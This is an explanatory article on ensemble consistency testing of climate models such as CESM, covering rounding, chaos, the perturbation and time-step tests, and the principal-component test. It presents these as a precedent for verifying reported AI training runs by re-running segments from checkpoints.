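# Ensemble consistency testing of climate models as a precedent for verifying AI training runs

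## Why the same program gives different results on different machines

Ensemble consistency testing is a statistical method for deciding whether a climate model still behaves as it did before someone moved it to another computer, switched its compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) or rewrote part of its code. Climate and weather centres need it because their models rarely give exactly the same numbers after such changes, even when nothing has gone wrong. Anyone who checks a company's AI training by repeating part of it on their own machines has a similar problem. Their numbers usually differ slightly from the ones the company reported, and they have to decide whether the difference has an innocent explanation.

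A climate model divides the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice into grid cells and calculates, in steps of perhaps half an hour, how temperature, wind, moisture and many other quantities change in each cell. Much of the work on testing concerns the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a global model whose development centres on the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) put its size at about 1.5 million lines of code in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, and Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) put it at more than 2.5 million in *The ensemble consistency test*. The code and the systems it runs on change constantly as new supercomputers arrive, compiler vendors release updates and programmers find faster ways to write loops. A port is a move to a new machine, compiler or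 software stack that is not meant to change the results. After each port, the developers need to know whether they still have the same model.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Almost every programming language has such a type, as Goldberg pointed out in his tutorial *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Double precision, the usual format for climate calculations, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. When a result needs more digits, the processor rounds it to the nearest number it can store.

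One rounding does little harm. The trouble is that the roundings depend on the order in which the processor does the sums. Take the numbers 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1, and add them in two ways:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Near 10¹⁶, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 falls exactly halfway between two storable numbers. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which is 10¹⁶, so the 1 is lost. On the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, without rounding, so the 1 is kept. Floating-point addition therefore lacks associativity, the property of exact addition that the grouping of a sum doesn't change the result.

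Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, added up lists of random numbers, shuffled them, and added them up again. The two totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 100 numbers and by as much as 4 × 10⁻¹³ with a million. They also ran one parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor without changing anything, and got five different answers that agreed to fifteen digits. When they forced the additions into a fixed order, all ten answers were identical. The largest of these differences exceeds the strictest tolerances, around 10⁻¹⁴, in the test suite of CP2K, a quantum-mechanics program.

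### What changes the order or the rounding

The simplest cause is a difference in the number of processors. A climate model gives each processor a patch of the globe. To find a global total, each processor adds up its own patch, and the machine then combines the partial sums. If the same model runs on 64 processors instead of 32, the patches are smaller, so the partial sums and their rounding differ. According to *Using accurate arithmetics to improve numerical reproducibility and stability in parallel applications*, these global sums are the operation most susceptible to rounding error in a parallel climate model.

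UCAR, the university consortium that runs NCAR, listed the other usual causes in an undated guide for developers of CESM's predecessor. Different compilers, and different versions of the same compiler, translate the same line of code into different sequences of instructions. Changing the optimization level, which controls how freely the compiler rearranges code for speed, also changes the instructions. Machines may also differ in how they represent numbers internally.

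Hardware adds further variation, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026, *OPEN-1B*) had to track down each source to train a language model that other people could reproduce exactly. A graphics processor (GPU) may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine them in a pattern specific to that chip. Some chips offer a fused multiply-add (FMA), an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two, and compilers differ in when they use it. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Each platform also ships its own random number generator, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each.

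Programmers can remove some of this variation. *An order-invariant real-to-integer conversion sum* describes a method, used in an earth system model, that converts each floating-point value into a set of long integers before summing. Integer addition is exact, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the additions. But fixing global sums doesn't remove the differences that arise when a compiler fuses a multiplication with an addition in, for example, the cloud code. CESM should give bit-for-bit identical output, with every binary digit the same, when someone repeats a run with the same version and settings on the same machine with the same number of processors.

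### How a chaotic model amplifies a rounding difference

A difference in the sixteenth digit matters to climate scientists mainly because it can grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this by accident when he restarted a simulation with numbers typed in from an earlier printout. An hour later, after the computer had simulated about two months of weather, the new results looked nothing like the old ones. DART's *The Lorenz 63 model and its relevance to data assimilation* quotes his recollection that he immediately suspected a weak vacuum tube. When he compared the printouts, he saw that the new values had first repeated the old ones, then differed by about one unit in the last decimal place, then by more. This steady growth from a tiny difference ruled out a hardware fault. According to APS, the American Physical Society, the computer's memory had held .506127, but the printout had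 shown only .506.

In a chaotic system a small initial difference δ₀ grows, on average, roughly exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The constant λ measures how fast neighbouring states of the system move apart. The difference between two runs stops growing once it is about as large as the difference between any two unrelated states of the system. An initial error δ₀ takes a time ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ to grow to size Δ, so using higher precision to make the initial error a thousand times smaller delays the divergence by only about 6.9/λ and does not prevent it.

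Baker and colleagues changed the starting temperatures in CESM by about 10⁻¹⁴, close to the smallest change that double precision can register. Within a few simulated hours, the difference had grown as large as the errors in the observed weather from which real forecasts start. *A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) traces this fast growth to the parameterizations, the parts of the code that stand in for clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the grid. When the equations of fluid motion were run without them, a temperature difference of this kind reached only about 10⁻¹² degrees after two simulated days. The parameterizations make large adjustments at each half-hour step. Some divide by very small numbers, which makes an error several orders of magnitude larger at once. Others contain "if" statements, so two nearly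 equal values on opposite sides of a threshold send the calculation down different branches. The radiation code also took the seeds for its random numbers from the least significant digits of the air pressure, which are the digits that rounding changes.

Song, Qiao and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of parallel computational uncertainty on simulations*, measured how far apart honest runs can end up. They ran CESM's predecessor on one machine and varied only the number of processors each component used. In 16 runs of 100 simulated years, the monthly global average sea surface temperature differed from the mean of the runs by up to 0.2 °C. In the Niño3.4 region, the stretch of the equatorial Pacific that scientists watch for El Niño, the difference reached 2 °C, roughly the size of a strong El Niño. However, averages over more than 30 years hardly differed, and in all 16 runs the Pacific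 temperatures varied most strongly on a cycle of about two and a half years. The processor count had changed which years were warm without changing the climate. Such negligible differences produce a spread that climate scientists call the model's internal variability.

### Bit-for-bit comparison and the 400-year run

Weather and climate centres long relied on bit-for-bit comparison to check that a change had done no damage. The comparison takes little effort and no judgement, and matching outputs settle the question, but a mismatch gives almost no information. Price-Broncucia and colleagues note that a programming mistake breaks bit-for-bit identity, but so does a new machine, software library or compiler version, or a mathematically equivalent edit to the source code. They expect the growing use of GPUs to make identity even harder to achieve, and perhaps impossible.

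After some weeks of simulated weather, the size of the mismatch can't distinguish a harmless port from one with a bug either. Both will differ from the original by about as much as two unrelated weeks of weather differ from each other. A bug that warmed the tropical Pacific by half a degree would be hidden by the 2 °C difference that Song and colleagues got by changing only the number of processors, but it would show up in a long average.

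So NCAR compared averages over long simulations. According to Baker and colleagues, who replaced the procedure with a statistical test in 2015, someone ran the model on the new machine for several hundred simulated years, typically 400, compared the output with the same simulation from a "trusted" machine, and took the results to a senior climate scientist for approval. Wan and colleagues called this kind of review "Subjective Independent Examination and Verification by Experts", or SIEVE, and guessed that it was the most common method in many modelling groups.

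Having experts review a 400-year simulation was slow. Each simulated year starts from the end of the one before, so extra processors shorten the wait only up to a point. Baker and colleagues estimated that a version of the model without an active ocean would take a couple of hours per simulated year on just under a thousand cores. At that speed, 400 years take about a month. Every new compiler required a review, as did every new machine. The verdict also depended on the reviewer. Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* that experts have no standard way of comparing model output and tend to look at what interests them. Baker and colleagues add that developers and users had limited scope to introduce faster versions of the code, because they had no simple way to show that the changes were harmless.

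### Re-running a segment of AI training

Training a neural network, like running a climate simulation, is a long chain of steps, each of which starts from the numbers the last one produced. At each step the program feeds a batch of data through the network and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. It periodically saves a checkpoint, which holds the weights and the other numbers needed to resume. If the party that trained the model (the trainer) reports its data, code and checkpoints, a second party (the verifier) can load one checkpoint, run the declared steps on the declared data, and compare the result with the next reported checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this procedure to prove who had trained a model, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adopted it for enforcing rules on large-scale training. A verifier who re-runs ten of a thousand segments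 between checkpoints does only about one per cent of the original computation, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the procedure among the ways for an outside party to check a data centre's claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes the same procedure for physics simulations, with saved simulation states in place of checkpoints.

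The two sets of weights will usually not match exactly, for the reasons above. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained one small network 1,000 times on identical inputs, with a single order-dependent addition as the only source of variation, and got 1,000 different sets of weights that performed about equally well. Changing the chip makes exact agreement harder. In tests of AI models answering queries rather than training, *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical outputs on different machines with the same type of GPU, but no matches between two generations of Nvidia GPU. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) warns that such discrepancies can accumulate over a training run until the weights and the model's predictions differ. *Proof-of-Learning* therefore has the verifier accept any result within a distance δ of the reported weights, and δ has to suit the hardware, the network, the data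 and the length of the segment. *SciCheck* (2026) bases its tolerance on how much the verifier's own honest re-runs vary, much as a climate scientist would use internal variability. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) offers some support for that approach, since it found that two re-runs of a small language model differed from each other about as much as one of them differed from the original.

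Exact agreement between machines is possible but expensive. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model of 1.61 billion parameters with every sum in a fixed order, no fused instructions and a random-number generator that gives the same values on any chip. Anyone can replay a step of that run on a single consumer device and compare the result bit for bit. They point out that the deterministic mode in standard AI software does not achieve this, because it only makes a computation repeatable on the same machine. On the cluster they used, their method cost about five times as much as optimized standard software. A trainer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run is unlikely to accept that increase unless forced to, so for most runs the verifier will have to judge whether an inexact match is close enough.

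The two fields use "verification" to mean different things. Baker and colleagues use it for checking that a program correctly implements the model its designers described, and keep "validation" for the question of how well the model represents the real climate. The UCAR guide, however, uses "port validation" for showing that two simulations differ only through rounding. In proposals for AI, verification means establishing that a trainer's account of its own run is true. The trainer may have reasons to lie, whereas a climate developer who ports a model wants to find any bugs.

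The climate tests detect when a new configuration (the combination of code, compiler, settings and hardware) gives results distinguishable from those of an accepted one. They cannot determine which is correct, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues allow that the changed version might approximate the physics better. A verifier who finds a mismatch in a training segment must likewise find its source, which could be the trainer's report or the verifier's own equipment. *EigenAI* traces some of the mismatched outputs in its testing to faulty memory.

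## Early tests that tracked the growth of rounding errors

In *The Accumulation of Rounding Errors and Port Validation for Global Atmospheric Models* (1997), Rosinski and Williamson, both at NCAR, proposed a check that needs far less computation than a 400-year run. Porting a model to a new machine introduces rounding differences, and so does making a tiny change to the starting temperature on a machine that scientists already trust. Comparing runs with and without that change on the trusted machine shows how fast the model amplifies rounding differences when nothing is wrong. When a user of NCAR's atmosphere model asked on its mailing list how large a difference was acceptable, Rosinski replied in *Re: Precision problems with CCM3* (1997) that runs on two machines should diverge no faster than two runs on the trusted machine, one of them slightly perturbed.

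### The perturbation growth test

The test needs three runs of about two simulated days: one on the trusted machine, one on the same machine with random changes of order 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting temperatures, and one on the new machine. At every time step, a script compares temperatures across the grid and calculates the root mean square (RMS) difference, the square root of the average squared difference. NCAR's *Port Validation for CAM with the cam4 physics package* weights this average by the mass of air in each cell. The RMS difference between the two trusted runs, plotted against time, is the reference curve, which is compared with the curve for the difference between the unperturbed trusted run and the run on the new machine.

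Rosinski and Williamson set three conditions, which Wan and colleagues restate:

1. During the first few time steps, differences between the original and ported solutions should be "within 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of machine rounding".
2. During the first few days, the difference between the two solutions should not grow more than the initial perturbation does.
3. The long-term statistics of the ported model should represent the climate that the old code produced in its old environment.

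The two-day test covers the first two conditions. At ordinary air temperatures, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 3 to 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ K apart, so Condition 1 allows a difference of up to a few times 10⁻¹² K. The invented numbers below show how the conditions apply to two ports.

| Simulated time | RMS difference on trusted machine (K) | Port A (K) | Port B (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
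| 12 hours | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 24 hours | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 48 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻² |

On the trusted machine, the difference grows tenfold every 12 hours, so the growth constant λ is about 0.19 per hour. Port A starts with twice the difference but grows at the same rate, so it passes. Port B meets Condition 1 but then fails Condition 2, which could happen if a faulty routine ran only once an hour.

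When Rosinski and Williamson compared a Cray supercomputer with an IBM workstation, the initial difference was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ K, more than simple rounding would explain. They concluded that a model's everyday configuration might need to be changed before a port could satisfy Condition 1. NCAR's *How do I verify that my port of the CCM* warns users that machines with different number formats must start from identical tables of mathematical constants.

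Serious mistakes were easy to spot. In UCAR's examples, an accidental change to the greenhouse gas concentrations violated both conditions, and so did a 15 per cent increase in a diffusion coefficient, which controls how strongly the model smooths small-scale differences. NCAR's developers found that a failing port usually exceeded the reference curve by many orders of magnitude within a few steps. But they had no numerical rule for how closely the curves had to match. UCAR describes one port as a "fuzzy" pass because its curve jumped away from the reference but stopped about four orders of magnitude below the level typical of large differences in the solution.

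Passing the test was weaker evidence than failing it. NCAR used the test to find faulty ports before running a full climate simulation, and still relied on that simulation for final assurance. UCAR gives an example of a bad port that passed. Someone deliberately lowered the ocean model's vertical diffusion, but the ocean and atmosphere exchanged data only once per simulated day. By the time the atmosphere received the altered ocean data, the ocean error had already reached the level at which rounding differences saturate, so the curves looked normal.

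### Why it failed on newer models

The test requires a rounding-level change on the trusted machine to stay within one to two orders of magnitude of rounding for the first few steps. Rosinski and Williamson's model met this requirement, which Wan and colleagues call "Condition 0", but later models did not. When a model doesn't meet it, every port fails Condition 1, including correct ones. Condition 2 becomes too easy to satisfy, because the reference curve rises so quickly that a faulty port's differences can stay below it.

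The test became harder to run when NCAR added a land-surface model. NCAR told users to turn on a special switch for the test and edit two lines of code, which worked in ordinary use but could turn a negligible difference into a sudden jump. One line converted the time of day into whole seconds by dropping the fraction, so a rounding error could turn 3,600 seconds into 3,599. The edit made it round to the nearest second instead. The other line compared the densities of neighbouring layers of lake water, and a difference in the last digit could reverse the outcome. The edit added a small margin to the comparison.

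By version 4 of the Community Atmosphere Model (CAM), the atmospheric part of CESM, developers could run the test only on an "aqua-planet", an imaginary Earth with no land, and only after disabling or rewriting several more pieces of code. Without those changes, the difference between two legitimate runs reached about 0.1 K within a few steps.

The test did not work for version 5, even on an aqua-planet. The model's parameterizations amplified rounding errors so strongly that, according to Baker and colleagues, differences exceeded the test's tolerances within the first few time steps. Wan and colleagues measured how much the long time step and the random numbers in the radiation code contributed to this growth. When they cut the time step from 1,800 seconds to one second, the difference after the same number of steps fell by a factor of roughly 1,800. Calculating radiation only once, at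 the start, reduced it by about another three orders of magnitude. NCAR directed users of version 5 to return to the full climate simulation.

Developers of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, still use the idea in a different form, checking for excess growth within a single time step, after each parameterization has run. According to E3SM's *OP-E8.4 Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit*, this lets them trace a large deviation to the routine responsible, which they could not do with the two-day curve. The comparison uses many starting states, several perturbations of each and a statistical test at the 95 per cent level, according to LIVVkit's *Extended Verification and Validation for Earth System Models*.

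### The time-step convergence test

Wan and colleagues wanted a test for version 5 that needed no changes to the code. Instead of comparing a port with the growth of rounding errors, they compared it with a larger error that every such model has. A model that advances in steps only approximates continuous change, and longer steps usually approximate it less well. In *Short-term time step convergence in a climate model* (2015), Wan and three co-authors ran version 5 for one simulated hour with steps of between 1,800 seconds and one second. Treating the one-second run as the truth, they found that the error in temperature followed roughly

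error ≈ C × (Δt)^0.4

where Δt is the length of the step and C is a constant. Halving the step therefore removes only about a quarter of the error.

This convergence occurs only when both runs solve the same equations. If a bug changes the equations, shorter steps bring the faulty model closer to its own solution, which differs from the original's. For a test run with two-second steps and an original run with one-second steps, the difference between their states S splits into two parts:

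S(test, 2 s) − S(original, 1 s) = [S(test, 2 s) − S(test, 1 s)] + [S(test, 1 s) − S(original, 1 s)]

The first bracket is the ordinary time-stepping error, and the second is the effect of whatever changed. If the second is negligible, the test run should be about as far from the original one-second run as the original two-second run is. A real change should increase the distance unless the two brackets cancel, and the test assumes they don't.

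Short time steps reduce the time-stepping error, which makes other changes easier to detect. When Wan and colleagues raised the humidity at which high clouds form from 80 to 90 per cent, the effect could not be distinguished from time-stepping error at the usual 1,800-second step, but it was clear at steps of a few seconds. The shortest step the model allows is one second.

To run the test, a developer first takes 12 starting states, one from each month of an earlier simulation. The accepted configuration runs for ten simulated minutes from each state, once with one-second steps and once with two-second steps. The new configuration then runs from the same states with two-second steps. For each variable ψ, the error relative to the one-second run is

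RMSD(ψ) = √[ Σ wᵢ Δp(i,k) (Δψ(i,k))² / Σ wᵢ Δp(i,k) ]

where Δψ(i,k) is the difference in column i at level k, wᵢ is the column's area, and Δp(i,k) is the pressure thickness of the layer, averaged over the two runs. Area times pressure thickness is proportional to the mass of air, so the formula gives each kilogram of air equal weight.

The test uses ten variables: temperature, humidity, north–south wind, the mass and number of cloud droplets, the mass and number of ice crystals, and the number of aerosol particles in three size classes. It calculates the error in each variable separately over land and ocean, which gives 20 errors. For each, it subtracts the accepted configuration's error from the new one's and uses a one-sided t test to check whether the average of the 12 differences is significantly above zero. The new configuration fails if the smallest of the 20 probabilities from these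 t tests is below 0.5 per cent at every check between the fifth and tenth minutes.

Requiring a run of low values reduces false alarms. If the 20 probabilities were independent, at least one would fall below 0.5 per cent by chance about 9.5 per cent of the time. The smallest of the 20 would average about 5 per cent, compared with observed averages of between 4.5 and 11 per cent in the cases that passed. But results from successive minutes are closely related, so this calculation does not give the false positive rate of the whole test. Wan and colleagues did not measure that rate.

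Wan and colleagues tried 16 cases. Two changes of machine or compiler passed, as did two edits meant to speed up the code. An aggressive compiler setting known to produce wrong answers failed, with 16 of the 20 errors significantly too large. All 11 changes to the model's physical or numerical settings also failed. Wan and colleagues had correctly predicted the outcome in 15 cases and made no prediction for the other, a routine rewritten in single precision, which passed. However, they chose the threshold and the five-minute window empirically and reported no separate cases for checking them. Most of the failing cases were deliberate changes to settings, and ordinary programming mistakes might be harder to find.

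The test nearly missed a change to dust emissions, which showed up in only one of the 20 errors, the number of large aerosol particles over land. If the test had left out aerosols, or combined land and ocean, it would have passed the changed model. The team also applied the 1997 test to this change, using one-second time steps to slow the growth of rounding errors. In all 12 runs, the temperature difference reached the reference curve but never rose above it, so the older test would have missed the change.

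The test can't detect some faults at any threshold. It can't find mistakes in quantities that the model calculates only for output, such as the daily maximum temperature, because those quantities never affect the simulation. It also misses faults in code that a ten-minute run doesn't use, such as the routines that read and write restart files. The test needs little computation, though. Testing a new configuration takes 3,600 time steps in all, as many as 75 days of ordinary simulation. The 12 runs are independent, and on the supercomputer Titan they often finished within half an hour of submission.

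### Comparing trajectories and comparing distributions

Both tests start two runs from the same state and compare them point by point at the same simulated time, before chaos makes them diverge widely. Re-running a segment of AI training from a reported checkpoint is the same kind of comparison. The alternative is to let the runs diverge and test whether the new results could have come from the same distribution as the accepted ones.

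To compare trajectories, the tester needs the exact starting state and inputs, and usually output at full precision. CESM normally saves its output in single precision, with about seven significant digits, which would erase a difference of 10⁻¹² K. Rounding differences must also grow slowly enough for a real error to stand out. At the growth rate in the table above, a difference of 10⁻¹² K would take about six days to reach 1 K. In version 4 without its special edits, the useful period ended after a few steps. Wan and colleagues extended this period by using very short steps and a less demanding standard than rounding error, but noise still delayed detection. With radiation calculated every other step, one of their faulty cases looked like the correct ones for the first three minutes, but with radiation calculated only once, it stood out after one minute.

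To be detected, a fault must also take effect and reach a variable the test measures before that period ends. The ocean error in UCAR's example did not reach the atmosphere in time. A comparison of distributions can run long enough for such an error to spread, but averaging may then hide it. When Wan and colleagues changed the model's horizontal diffusion by 10 per cent, the altered model failed their test within minutes but passed the one Baker and colleagues introduced in 2015, because global annual averages barely moved. Wan and colleagues expected other subtle changes to pass the ten-minute test and fail the year-long one.

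Short tests are still possible when rounding errors grow fast. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Nine time steps*, compared distributions after only nine steps of version 5, by which time honest runs had already diverged too far for the 1997 test. They needed a measure of how widely honest runs spread, which one perturbed run can't provide. For this reason, Baker and colleagues, including Williamson, had applied the tiny temperature perturbation from 1997 to a whole ensemble of runs.

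## The 2015 consistency test for the Community Earth System Model

Under NCAR's old procedure, a senior scientist had to decide whether a new machine produced the same climate as the old one, without an exact definition of "the same climate". Hammerling, Baker and colleagues explain in *Contained Chaos* (2023) that the team behind the 2015 test instead asked whether the new output could have come from the same distribution as output from a configuration that climate scientists already accepted. To answer this, Baker and colleagues needed a reference ensemble, meaning many runs of the accepted configuration that differ only by tiny perturbations, and a few runs of the new configuration to compare with it. They called the test CESM-ECT, for "ensemble consistency test".

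"A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model" describes the test as coarse-grained. A failure means that something may be wrong in the code, the compiler or the machine, but developers have to find the cause by other means.

### Building the reference ensemble

Baker and colleagues generated the ensemble on Yellowstone, NCAR's supercomputer, using an Intel compiler at its normal optimization level. They ran the model 151 times, for one simulated year each. The runs had the same settings and the same starting state, apart from random changes of order 10⁻¹⁴ to the temperatures throughout the atmosphere. The model simulated the atmosphere and land but took the ocean and the extent of the sea ice from fixed data. The 151 simulated years are more than a third of the old 400-year simulation, but the runs can be done in parallel, so on a large enough machine the whole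 ensemble takes a couple of hours instead of a month.

One year is too short to establish a climate but long enough for the effects of the perturbation to spread, and the test compares one-year runs only with each other. The weather differs between runs, but their statistical properties should be the same.

The test uses only the atmosphere model's output, because changes spread faster through the atmosphere than through the ocean, ice or land, and because the atmosphere model produces a wide range of variables. A serious atmospheric fault would affect the rest of a fully coupled model. But passing the test doesn't rule out faults in the other components, and a fault in the ocean code could not show up in runs that read ocean conditions from a file.

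By default, the atmosphere model writes out 134 variables. Baker and colleagues left out 14 that duplicated others or never varied between runs, such as the fraction of each cell covered by land. Of the 120 that remained, 78 have one value for each of the grid's 48,602 columns, and 42 have a value at each of 30 levels, or about 1.5 million values apiece. The test averages each variable over the year and then over the globe, giving larger cells more weight, which reduces a run to 120 numbers. Ordinary single-precision output is precise enough for this, though it wasn't for the earlier tests that tracked rounding errors from step to step.

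### Why the test needs principal components

A count of how many of the 120 averages fall outside their ranges in the ensemble would be hard to interpret, because many of the variables carry nearly the same information. Baker and colleagues found 52 with correlations above 0.9. Their *Response to review RC C926* (2015) gives the example of 26 imaginary variables, A to Z, of which A to F depend on one another. A fault that affects A will put six variables out of range, while a fault that affects Z may be just as serious but will put only one out of range. Any cut-off based on the number of failures would therefore be arbitrary. It would also be hard to work out the false positive rate, which is how often the test fails a run from the accepted configuration.

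They therefore converted the variables into principal components (PCs). A PC is a weighted combination of all the variables that has no correlation with the other combinations across the reference ensemble. The conversion starts by standardizing each variable:

vⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here xⱼ is the global annual average of variable j in one run, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that average over the 151 runs. Without this step, variables with large numerical values, such as pressure in pascals, would outweigh variables with small ones.

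The next step is to calculate how every pair of standardized variables varies together, which gives a 120 × 120 covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors supply the weights. The first eigenvector defines the combination that varies most across the ensemble. The second defines the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on down to the 120th. A run's score on PC k is

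sₖ = Σⱼ pⱼₖ vⱼ

where pⱼₖ is the weight of variable j in that PC. In the 2015 ensemble, the first PC accounted for about 21 per cent of the total variance and the second for about 17 per cent. Had the 120 variables been unrelated, each PC would have accounted for less than 1 per cent.

An invented example with two variables shows what the conversion does. Suppose that the global averages of temperature and humidity have a correlation of 0.95 across the ensemble, because warm years are nearly always humid years. After standardization, their covariance matrix is

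[1, 0.95; 0.95, 1]

and the two PCs are

PC1 = (temperature + humidity) / √2, with variance 1.95

PC2 = (temperature − humidity) / √2, with variance 0.05

PC1 measures how warm and humid the year was overall and accounts for 97.5 per cent of the variance. PC2 measures how far temperature and humidity departed from their usual relationship. The table gives all values in standard deviations so that scores can be compared with the ensemble. One standard deviation is 1.40 for PC1 and 0.22 for PC2.

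| New run | Temperature | Humidity | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fairly warm and humid | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B: very warm and humid | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C: warm but dry | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 6.3 |

With a limit of two standard deviations, run A passes by either method. In run B, both variables are out of range but only one PC is, so the test counts a single disturbance once. Run C would pass a check of the separate variables, since each is only one standard deviation from its mean. But it is both warm and dry, a combination found in no year of the ensemble, and its PC2 score is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Hammerling and colleagues regard this sensitivity to the relationships between variables as the key property of the method.

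The ensemble must have more runs than variables to estimate all the principal components, which is why it has 151 runs for 120 variables.

### The decision rule

A developer who wants to test a new configuration runs it three times for one simulated year, each time with a perturbation picked at random from those used for the ensemble. The test reduces each run to 120 averages, standardizes them with the ensemble's means and standard deviations, and applies the ensemble's weights. It then compares the first 50 scores with an acceptance region, the range of values that it treats as consistent. For each PC, the region extends two standard deviations either side of the ensemble mean, which is zero:

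−2σₖ ≤ sₖ ≤ 2σₖ

where σₖ is now the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores on PC k.

**The new configuration fails if at least three PCs each lie outside their acceptance regions in at least two of the three runs.**

A single score outside the region is weak evidence of a problem. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 5 per cent of them will lie outside by chance, so a run with no real change will typically have two or three such scores among its 50. The PCs affected by chance will usually differ from run to run, whereas a real change should affect the same ones repeatedly. Suppose that PC 4 falls outside the region in the first and second runs, PC 17 in the second and third, and PC 31 in the first and third. The configuration fails because three PCs have each fallen outside twice. If 20 PCs fall outside in the first run and none in the others, it passes, so the test could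 miss a hardware fault that disturbed only one of the three runs. Very severe damage to one run would probably still cause a failure. If nearly all 50 PCs fell outside in that run, almost any PC that fell outside by chance in another would have done so twice, and three such PCs are enough to fail the configuration.

Baker and colleagues chose these numbers by simulating many combinations of limits and cut-offs until they found one with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. A later calculation by Hammerling and colleagues, which assumes ideal, normally distributed data, gives 0.35 per cent.

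Most users never have to create an ensemble. CESM's developers make one whenever a deliberate scientific change alters the model's climate, which happens several times a year, and include a summary file with each version of the model. The file holds the means, standard deviations and PC weights. Users produce three runs on their own machine and compare them with the file. They can also upload the runs to a web page that does the comparison, according to *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)*, documentation from ESMCI, which maintains the software for setting up CESM runs.

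### Harmless changes and altered settings

On Yellowstone, Baker and colleagues first tested five changes that should have affected only rounding. They turned off compiler optimization, moved to a newer Intel compiler, switched to compilers from PGI and GNU, and ran the atmosphere model without threading, a way of sharing work between processor cores. All five passed, though the GNU compiler came closest to failing. Two of its principal components fell outside the expected range in at least two runs, compared with one or none for the other changes.

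They then changed the model's settings in 11 ways that climate scientists expected to alter the simulated climate. NCAR used most of the new values in other configurations of the same model, for example at higher resolution, so a user could plausibly have set them by accident.

| Setting changed | Default → new value | PCs failing in at least two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of cloud water to rain in deep convection, over ocean | 0.045 → 0.0035 | 45 |
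| Minimum relative humidity for low clouds | 0.8975 → 0.85 | 44 |
| Removal of aerosols by rain, first factor | 0.4 → 1.0 | 43 |
| Removal of aerosols by rain, second factor | 0.1 → 1.0 | 36 |
| Diffusion of layer thickness | changed | 35 |
| Conversion of cloud water to rain in deep convection, over land | 0.0059 → 0.0035 | 33 |
| Minimum relative humidity for high clouds | 0.8 → 0.9 | 30 |
| Cloud fraction in deep convection | 0.10 → 0.14 | 27 |
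| Mixing at the tops of shallow clouds | 5 → 10 | 24 |
| Dust emissions | 0.55 → 0.45 | 9 |
| Horizontal diffusion | changed | 1 |

Ten of the 11 parameter changes failed the test, nearly all by a wide margin. Changing the humidity threshold for low clouds by only about 5 per cent caused 44 of the 50 principal components to fail. The change to dust emissions failed by the smallest margin, and the ten-minute test of Wan and colleagues later almost failed to detect it.

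The change to horizontal diffusion passed, which Baker and colleagues had not expected. It barely changed the global annual averages, like the diffusion change that Wan and colleagues later tried, although it probably affected extremes such as heavy rain. Hammerling and colleagues now list "mean captures the signal" among the conditions for using the method, along with a large number of output variables and enough runs to estimate how those variables vary together.

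It is hard to turn ten out of 11 into an estimate of the test's power, the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. The scientists picked settings they already believed would matter, and Baker and colleagues didn't make any of the changes progressively smaller to see where the test stopped detecting them.

### Nine configurations on other machines

Baker and colleagues next ran the unchanged model on eight other machines that NCAR supported, using two compilers on one of them, and compared the results with the Yellowstone ensemble. These tests had no agreed right answer. The team expected all nine configurations to pass, but three failed.

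| Machine | Hardware | Compiler | PCs failing in at least two runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Cray XE6 | PGI | 1 | Pass |
| Blue Waters | Cray XE6 | PGI | 5 | Fail |
| Edison | Cray XC30 | Intel | 1 | Pass |
| Eos | Cray XC30 | Intel | 4 | Fail |
| Mira | IBM Blue Gene/Q | IBM | 5 | Fail |
| Janus | Intel Westmere | Intel | 1 | Pass |
| Titan | AMD Opteron | PGI | 0 | Pass |
| Goldbach | Intel Xeon | Intel | 0 | Pass |
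| Goldbach | Intel Xeon | PGI | 0 | Pass |

The failures were narrow, with four or five failing PCs against a cut-off of three. Hopper and Blue Waters were the same Cray model with the same make of compiler, yet one passed and the other failed. The same was true of Edison and Eos.

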